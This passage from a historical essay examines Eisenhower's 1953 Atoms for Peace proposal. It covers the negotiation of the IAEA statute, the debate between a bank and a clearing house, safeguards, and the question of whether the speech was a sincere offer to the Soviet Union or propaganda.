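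This reply dropped one of Eisenhower's four aims from December, which was to begin reducing the stockpiles. In *Atoms for Peace: The New International Atomic Energy Agency*, Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), who had both worked on the American side of the negotiations, pointed out the inconsistency. They also quoted Strauss, who was still saying in 1956 that the agency would divert "important amounts of fissionable material" from bomb arsenals.

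The American promise of safeguards also brought back inspection, at least for countries that received material. According to Meyers, State Department officials had already agreed in February that the agency's power to verify what became of its material implied a right to inspect. The Soviet objection was correct about the physics, and the only good answer to it was to accept some of the inspection that Eisenhower had at first hoped to avoid.

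Moscow did not oppose nuclear power itself. On 1 July 1954 the CIA's *Current Intelligence Bulletin* (1954) noted that the Soviet Union had announced the opening of an atomic power station. In September the Soviet government said it was willing to examine American ideas about safeguards, and in August 1955 experts from six countries discussed safeguards for several days in Geneva. The physicist Isidor Rabi, who led the American delegation, found the Soviet experts unenthusiastic about inspection but no longer inclined to deny that it could work. On 1 October the Soviet government went further and proposed that the agency have its own inspectors to check how countries used the material it gave them. The Soviet Union gave up little by proposing this, since the inspectors would visit countries that received help and would have no right to enter Soviet weapons plants.

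### From bank to broker

By then the American plan had changed. In the summer of 1954, with the Soviet talks stalled, the United States turned to Britain and Canada, and then to France, Belgium and South Africa. Australia and Portugal joined later. All the countries added after Britain and Canada, except France, were included because they produced uranium. The new American draft, which the government never published, was probably the *Preliminary Outline of an International Atomic Energy Agency* (1954), dated 8 September. It treated the agency more as a broker than as a pool. The March outline had referred to furnishing nuclear materials for peaceful needs, but in the September text the agency would only "arrange for" them.

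British officials had a similar agency in mind. *Pages 71-72 from FO 371 110691* (2023), an archive's summary of a Foreign Office file, describes a broker and technical adviser that would neither run reactors nor act as a bank. It would keep a small working stock supplied by contributing countries and sell to customers who wanted to build reactors. The agency was not to be regarded as a plan for general disarmament or for international control of atomic energy.

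The idea of a bank survived. In March 1955 the Americans, British and Canadians produced a draft that allowed the agency to do both jobs, and in April the United States again urged Moscow to contribute to a pool. In July the Soviet government offered 50 kilograms of fissile material, but it seemed to want suppliers to send material directly to the countries that asked for it. By October it had accepted an agency that would itself take custody of material.

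Seventy countries signed the agency's statute on 26 October 1956. It allows the agency to be either a bank or, in the negotiators' phrase, a "clearing house", but its rules favoured the clearing house. A country that promised material could keep it at home until the agency said where to send it, and the agency would store material only if the supplier wanted it to or if the agency needed some for its own work. The statute also forbids the agency to concentrate large amounts in any one country or region. Bechhoefer and Stein thought Vienna, the planned headquarters, was a poor place to store the material. They suggested an island, where the staff could dump everything into the sea in an emergency.

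The amounts on offer were small at first. In November 1954 Britain promised 20 kilograms. At about the same time the United States set aside 100, according to the Operations Coordinating Board's *Progress Report on Nuclear Energy Projects and Related Information Programs* (1954). The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, so the British and Soviet offers together were roughly enough for one bomb of that crude design.

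On the day of the signing, Strauss announced that the United States would make 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 available, 100 times the Soviet offer, and match whatever all other members supplied up to July 1960. If both countries had taken these amounts from their weapon stocks, the American lead would have shrunk unless it was already greater than 100 to 1. The United States was therefore not trying to widen its lead through the pool. The offer also differed from the gift Eisenhower had described, because the agency would receive the uranium only as its approved projects needed it, on terms still to be agreed.

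The 1956 conference also returned to the problem of plutonium. The draft statute let the agency decide what happened to almost all the plutonium from reactors it helped, and India objected that this would give the agency lasting power over countries' economies. Under the compromise, countries could keep as much plutonium as they could use for research or in reactors they already had or were building, still subject to agency inspection, but had to deposit the rest with the agency. This was at last a working answer to Molotov's point, though only for countries that accepted the agency's help.

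India's delegate raised another difficulty with the whole idea of separating peaceful material from military material. If the agency supplied fuel for the power stations of a country with a weapons programme, he argued, that country could put the same amount of its own material into bombs, however carefully the agency guarded what it had supplied. He wanted to bar any such country from receiving help, but the conference did not adopt his rule.

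Meanwhile, the United States was building its own network of agreements with other countries. A special government report from December 1954, *Program to Develop Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy*, described help for friendly countries while the negotiations continued, including a reactor training school due to open at Argonne National Laboratory in March 1955. By early 1957 Washington had negotiated 41 agreements with 39 countries. Thirty-four of the agreements covered research reactors and seven covered power.

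These agreements competed with the agency. They generally promised fuel for at least five years, while initial commitments under the agency's statute ran for only one year unless the board decided otherwise. A country that could get better terms from the United States had little reason to apply to the agency, and Bechhoefer and Stein warned that practically every feasible project might end up outside it.

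They expected the agency's safeguards to delay new countries' weapons programmes, and perhaps prevent some, but to do little or nothing to reduce the American, British and Soviet arsenals. To reduce those, they thought, the great powers would have to accept an American proposal from the disarmament talks to devote all future production of fissile material to peaceful uses under adequate controls. Bowie had said that a pool need not address production. The great powers had not agreed to limit it when the agency's General Conference and Board of Governors first met in October 1957, and the agency never became the large store of material from the arsenals that Eisenhower had described.

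## Was the speech meant as an offer to the Soviet Union, as propaganda against it, or as both?

On 2 October 1953, C.D. Jackson told Eisenhower in a White House memorandum that the speech lacked a "package" of new proposals, and he set three conditions for one. The Soviets had to be able to accept the proposals if they had "a shred of co-existential reasonableness or desire". If they accepted, even in part, the Western position must not suffer seriously. If they refused or dragged their feet, the proposals had to make ordinary people everywhere brace for trouble and hold the Russians morally responsible for the arms race, and perhaps for a war. Jackson saw no conflict between this propaganda aim and higher ones, and he ended by telling Eisenhower that the speech could "save mankind".

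The offer would help the United States whether or not the Soviet Union accepted it. If the Soviets joined the proposed pool of nuclear material, the United States would give up a little uranium and gain a first working agreement with its rival. If they refused, the United States could cite the refusal against them for years.

For the same reason, the memorandum is poor evidence of which answer Jackson or Eisenhower wanted. A government hoping for a refusal would still have to offer something that looked acceptable, because nobody blames a country for turning down bad terms, while one hoping for agreement would still protect itself against a bad bargain and prepare to explain a failure. Officials' private statements and actions are better evidence, especially whether they prepared for the Soviets to accept.

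### Talk of peace and plans for retaliation

Eisenhower had already appealed for peace on 16 April, six weeks after Stalin's death, in "The Chance for Peace", a speech to newspaper editors in Washington. He said that every gun, warship and rocket was a theft from people who were hungry and cold, and he asked the new Soviet leaders to prove by their actions that they wanted peace, beginning with an armistice in Korea. The speech won praise abroad, but according to *Candor And Korea*, Henry Cabot Lodge told the Cabinet in July that the public saw "no real followup". The December offer was easier for Moscow to accept because Eisenhower no longer asked the Soviets to move first.

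Between the two speeches, on 29 October, the National Security Council adopted NSC 162/2, a secret statement of basic security policy, and Eisenhower approved it the next day. The council emphasized "the capability of inflicting massive retaliatory damage", which meant nuclear attack. In a war, the United States would consider nuclear weapons "to be as available for use as other munitions". The council did not want that sentence published unless it had considered the matter further. Its members also worried about the $3.8 billion budget deficit they expected in the 1954 fiscal year, and they wanted to deter the Soviet Union "at the lowest feasible cost".

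Five weeks later Eisenhower offered at the UN to turn atoms to peaceful use. The council had already explained why its policy needed something like this speech, so the speech may have been more than a cover for the policy. American bombers would depend on overseas bases for years, and the host governments would accept the risk only if they thought the bases made them safer. Many Europeans found American policy too rigid, feared it would drag them into a war, and wanted new efforts to negotiate with Moscow. The council concluded that to keep its allies' support, Washington had to persuade them that it really wanted settlements with Moscow. A public offer could do that even if the Soviets turned it down.

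In May, Under Secretary of State Walter Bedell Smith had reported that relations with the allies were "deteriorating daily", mainly over Korea. Three days before the speech, Eisenhower and Churchill met privately at Bermuda to discuss nuclear cooperation and the risk of renewed war in Korea, as Strauss (1953) recorded in *Eisenhower and Churchill Discuss Atomic Weapons, Nuclear Cooperation*.

The council saw negotiation as more than a show for allies. It called for a prompt decision on what system of arms control the United States would accept, and it thought that Soviet leaders might eventually want agreements. It also insisted that the possibility of a settlement must not slow the military build-up. A small pool met that condition because it would barely reduce the arsenals.

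### The Soviet answer

Moscow's first reaction was hostile. The Federation of American Scientists' *Newsletter* (1954) quotes Boris Leontyev, a leading Soviet commentator, who called the speech warmongering and accused Eisenhower of having "threatened atomic war".

The official reply on 21 December was much friendlier. The Soviet government said it was ready to join confidential talks, on the understanding that the talks would also cover its own proposal. Under that proposal, each country in the agreement would solemnly and unconditionally promise not to use atomic, hydrogen or other weapons of mass destruction.

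Ambassador Bohlen reported from Moscow that this amounted to accepting the idea of an international agency while criticising what Eisenhower wanted it to do. According to the CIA bulletin that carried his report, the Soviets objected that the pool would take only a small amount of material and that the arms race would continue without limits on the use of the bomb. CIA analysts added that they saw no hint that the Soviets were moving beyond earlier UN proposals or were willing to accept effective inspection.

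The newspaper columnist Walter Lippmann thought the Soviet position had changed. The Soviet Union had previously demanded a ban on making, owning and using atomic weapons, but now it would consider starting with a ban on use. To Lippmann, this implied that countries might legitimately keep the bomb to deter or answer an atomic attack. The wording gave some support to his reading, but the analysts were right that the old problem of inspection remained.

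The smaller demand, a promise never to use atomic weapons, was no easier for Washington to accept. The council had written in October that the West could not stop a full-scale Soviet attack from overrunning Western Europe, and that the main deterrent was American determination to use atomic weapons. The promise would have removed that deterrent without reducing the Soviet army. The Soviet proposal therefore met the conditions Jackson had set for an American one. It sounded reasonable to the public, would have helped Moscow if the Americans accepted it, and made them look bad if they refused.

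### Jackson's trap and a quarrel over disarmament

Jackson had counted on using a Soviet refusal, and by late December he worried that the public remembered the Soviet reply instead of the American offer. On 28 December he met officials from the State and Defense Departments, the CIA, the AEC and the Operations Coordinating Board (OCB), which carried out the council's policies. He then sent Eisenhower the memorandum he had given the officials and an account of the meeting, published as *The Special Assistant to the President (Jackson) to the President*.

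Some officials had been calling the Soviet note "diabolically clever". Jackson told them it took "exactly the line that we had anticipated weeks if not months ago". In his view, the Soviets could have said little else "short of admitting that they had been hopelessly trapped".

This is hard to accept in full. Jackson was writing after the event, to encourage discouraged colleagues. He could easily have predicted that the Soviets would raise a ban on atomic weapons, as they had for seven years. But in October he had written only about acceptance, refusal and delay, and had not considered that Moscow might agree to talk and make a popular proposal of its own. If he had expected this for months, he should have had an answer ready, but he described the responses he now suggested as "all off the top of the head".

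Jackson made nine suggestions. He wanted Strauss or Dulles to explain the proposal in a half-hour television talk, and someone to leak the news that a working group was preparing the details. Henri Hoppenot, the French representative at the UN, might criticise the Soviet tactic in a speech, preferably from France, where it would get more coverage in Western Europe. Jackson also thought a power reactor in Berlin would have an "absolutely electrifying" effect, and he wanted the American and West German governments and private industry to pay for it. The reactor could keep the electricity on if the Soviets blockaded the city again.

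He also wanted to remind Americans that Eisenhower had made two proposals at the UN. The first was to hold private talks on the atomic arms race. Jackson described the second, the pool, as partly "a device to give reality and substance to the first". But the officials at his meeting could not agree on what the talks would be about.

Bowie, for the State Department, believed the United States had shown it was ready to negotiate atomic disarmament without waiting for cuts in conventional forces. He based this on the wording of the speech and on Dulles's memory of two meetings before Bermuda. Frank Nash, for the Defense Department, called negotiating atomic disarmament separately "defense suicide". The Soviets had more men and conventional weapons, so if both countries gave up only their atomic weapons, the United States would be plainly weaker. It would also have to undo plans for forces that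 relied on atomic weapons even on the battlefield.

Jackson tried to end the argument by speaking for the president. He said that Eisenhower had never intended to pursue atomic disarmament by itself or to let any talks interfere with the planned atomic build-up, and that it was "ridiculous" to build a whole theory on one phrase in the speech. Everyone accepted this for the moment, but Jackson warned Eisenhower that only the president could settle the matter.

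The quarrel is useful evidence because nobody staged it for the public. Officials who thought the speech was only propaganda would have had no reason to argue about the American position in talks. But if Eisenhower had offered serious negotiations on atomic weapons, his advisers should have known before the speech what he was willing to negotiate.

### What Eisenhower said he wanted

The Eisenhower Foundation summarises Eisenhower's reply of 31 December in *Eisenhower Questions Nuclear Disarmament and Orders Further Study of America's Atomic Strategy* (1953). He was happy to start on the publicity plan if Dulles and Strauss agreed, but had reservations about Jackson's argument on disarmament. He thought total disarmament, as distinct from atomic disarmament, was largely unrealistic because the Soviet Union would never accept the strict inspection it would need.

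Eisenhower was also unsure about atomic disarmament, and asked what would happen to the American strategic position if atomic weapons disappeared. But he warned that the American lead should not by itself decide policy, because such weapons might favour a country willing to attack by surprise. He wanted to discuss the question with Jackson, Dulles, Wilson and Strauss. Three weeks after the speech, he had still not decided whether the United States would be safer without atomic weapons, and Jackson had been too quick to say what Eisenhower had never intended.

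In public Eisenhower sounded more certain. On 7 January 1954, in a passage reprinted by the Federation of American Scientists, he told Congress that the United States would gladly discuss its differences with Moscow whenever it saw a reasonable chance of results, and that he had made his UN proposals in this spirit. He added that military strength and closer alliances would put the country in a better position to negotiate. This matches NSC 162/2, in which the National Security Council had wanted to keep negotiation possible without slowing the military build-up.

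His government also followed up the offer in secret. On 29 December, Dulles instructed Bohlen to tell Molotov that Dulles would welcome an early discussion of where and how to hold talks (Dulles, 1953, *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*). Eisenhower approved the instructions by telephone. Dulles expected Britain, and possibly France and Canada, to take part, and had no fixed view on whether to work through the UN. Bohlen delivered the message on 31 December, but Molotov would not answer at once. The two governments soon arranged to begin preliminary talks in Washington on 11 January 1954. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Americans insisted on keeping the talks private so that nobody could use them for propaganda.

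A top secret telegram could not influence opinion in Paris or Delhi while it stayed secret. Washington could have intended to publish it later to show how patient it had been, but the simplest explanation is that Eisenhower and Dulles wanted to find out whether the Soviets would join the proposed pool of fissile material.

### The campaign and its audiences

Others in the government were already promoting the speech abroad. On 24 December the United States Information Agency, which ran American propaganda overseas, sent its posts the instruction *President's UN Speech* (1953). Agency officials called this the information programme's greatest task in several years. They wanted "every thinking man and woman" to understand what peaceful atomic energy could mean for their own families.

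The United States Information Agency (USIA) had a list of foreigners from 23 countries who had trained in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to use radioisotopes, which doctors and researchers use as tracers and sources of radiation. It told its posts to contact these trainees and scientists who had received American isotopes, and to encourage them to give broadcasts, write articles and get scientific meetings to endorse the president's proposal. USIA officials told the posts not to emphasise American gifts, and pointed out that Britain had supplied more isotopes to other countries than the United States had. They also warned against promising specific benefits to specific countries, because this might lead to "damaging disappointments".

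The OCB drew up a broader plan, which the Eisenhower Foundation summarises in *Operations Coordinating Board Develops a Strategy to Promote Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace* (1954). In a working draft of 4 February, the OCB's staff said the purpose was to open new possibilities for cooperation, and that the proposal would not immediately solve the problem of disarmament. They expected more Soviet attacks, and proposed to publicise the speech through films, television, schools, churches, unions and farm groups. But they also stressed that practical results would strengthen confidence abroad, and suggested an international scientific school in the United States and wider supplies of radioisotopes.

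The first reactions from friendly countries were what the National Security Council had wanted in October. The Paris newspaper *Le Monde*, whose Washington correspondent often criticized Eisenhower, wrote that he had restored American prestige in about half an hour. A Briton told the *Christian Science Monitor* that the recent mood had been close to despair, but that he now hoped for a small beginning with Moscow and renewed American leadership. David Cavers of Harvard Law School warned that the good effect could reverse once people understood the limits of the pool. He thought the Americans would also need new proposals on arms.

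Less is known about the Soviet public. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Nuclear Weapons in Soviet Propaganda*, a study for the CIA dated 23 December 1953, counted Radio Moscow's commentaries over the 18 months before August 1953. Only 101 of 112,040 (0.09 per cent) were on atomic subjects, compared with 8.8 per cent on the Korean War. Radio Moscow was especially careful with listeners at home and hardly ever mentioned radiation. A Soviet editor once explained the silence after Hiroshima by saying that "our people are much too upset by the whole damn thing".

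The Foreign Broadcast Information Service analysts were surprised that Soviet broadcasters also said so little about peaceful uses of the atom, which would have suited their large peace campaign. Eisenhower had chosen a theme that Moscow had left almost unused, and the analysts noted initial confusion in Soviet propaganda about his "atomic bank". Jackson could not have planned the speech from this study, which was finished two weeks after Eisenhower spoke. The study also covers only what Moscow broadcast, not what Soviet listeners believed. The analysts suspected that Soviet leaders themselves feared atomic weapons. If so, those leaders might have had their own reasons to accept a genuine offer.

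### How historians read the speech

Martin Medhurst, a scholar of political speech, argues that Eisenhower weighed his words and used half-truths and ambiguity for tactical reasons, contrary to the caricature of him as a muddled speaker. Jackson's three conditions support this reading. So does Dulles's answer when the British ambassador asked whether the UN would handle the talks. Dulles told him that Eisenhower had left the point vague on purpose. But the ambiguity about atomic disarmament looks less tactical, because it confused Eisenhower's own officials and his memorandum of 31 December suggests that he had not made up his mind.

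Voices of Democracy's *Lesson Plans for Secondary Educators*, based on an essay about the speech by Shawn Parry-Giles, another scholar of rhetoric, raises the possibility that talk of peace diverted attention from the arms build-up. It may have, but the administration made little effort to hide the build-up. Eisenhower boasted about the stockpile in the speech itself, and a week later Admiral Radford said publicly that atomic weapons had "virtually achieved conventional status" in the American forces. The council's private reasoning fits reassurance better than concealment. Allies knew about the bombs and needed to believe that Washington also wanted a settlement.

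Osgood (2006) argues in *Total Cold War* that propaganda was essential to Eisenhower's Cold War strategy, and his chapter on this campaign is titled "Spinning the friendly atom". The instructions to overseas posts and the OCB plan strongly support his view, but both date from after the speech on 8 December, so they are better evidence of how the government used it than of why Eisenhower gave it. The OCB's staff also wanted practical results to back up the publicity, so their campaign depended on at least part of the offer being genuine.

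In *Candor And Korea*, Ira Chernus connects the speech to the administration's effort to keep Americans worried enough to pay for a long Cold War but not so worried that they panicked. In *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace*, he treats the speech as an act of policy in its own right and argues that Eisenhower's rhetoric forced him into a position he had not meant to take. Bowie and Nash, for example, quarreled after one phrase in a speech led the State Department to think that the United States was committed to a kind of negotiation the military considered suicidal.

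In *Apocalypse Management*, Chernus also argues, against most historians, that Eisenhower never sought a genuine rapprochement with the Soviet Union. NSC 162/2 partly supports him, since the council expected Soviet hostility to last and saw little prospect of acceptable settlements. But Eisenhower could expect a long rivalry and still want a limited agreement. His secret approach to Molotov is hard to explain if he wanted only a refusal.

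According to Chernus, most historians have concluded that Eisenhower wanted better relations with the Soviet Union. If so, the pool was a sincere first step toward them. This reading best fits Eisenhower's own actions, since he thought of the pool himself, wanted a proposal small enough to be realistic, and followed it up privately. It fits Jackson less well, because he had wanted from the start to make the Russians take the blame. Although Eisenhower seems to have meant the first step, he had not worked out the second. When the Soviets agreed to talk, his advisers were still arguing about whether the United States could safely discuss atomic weapons separately from other issues.
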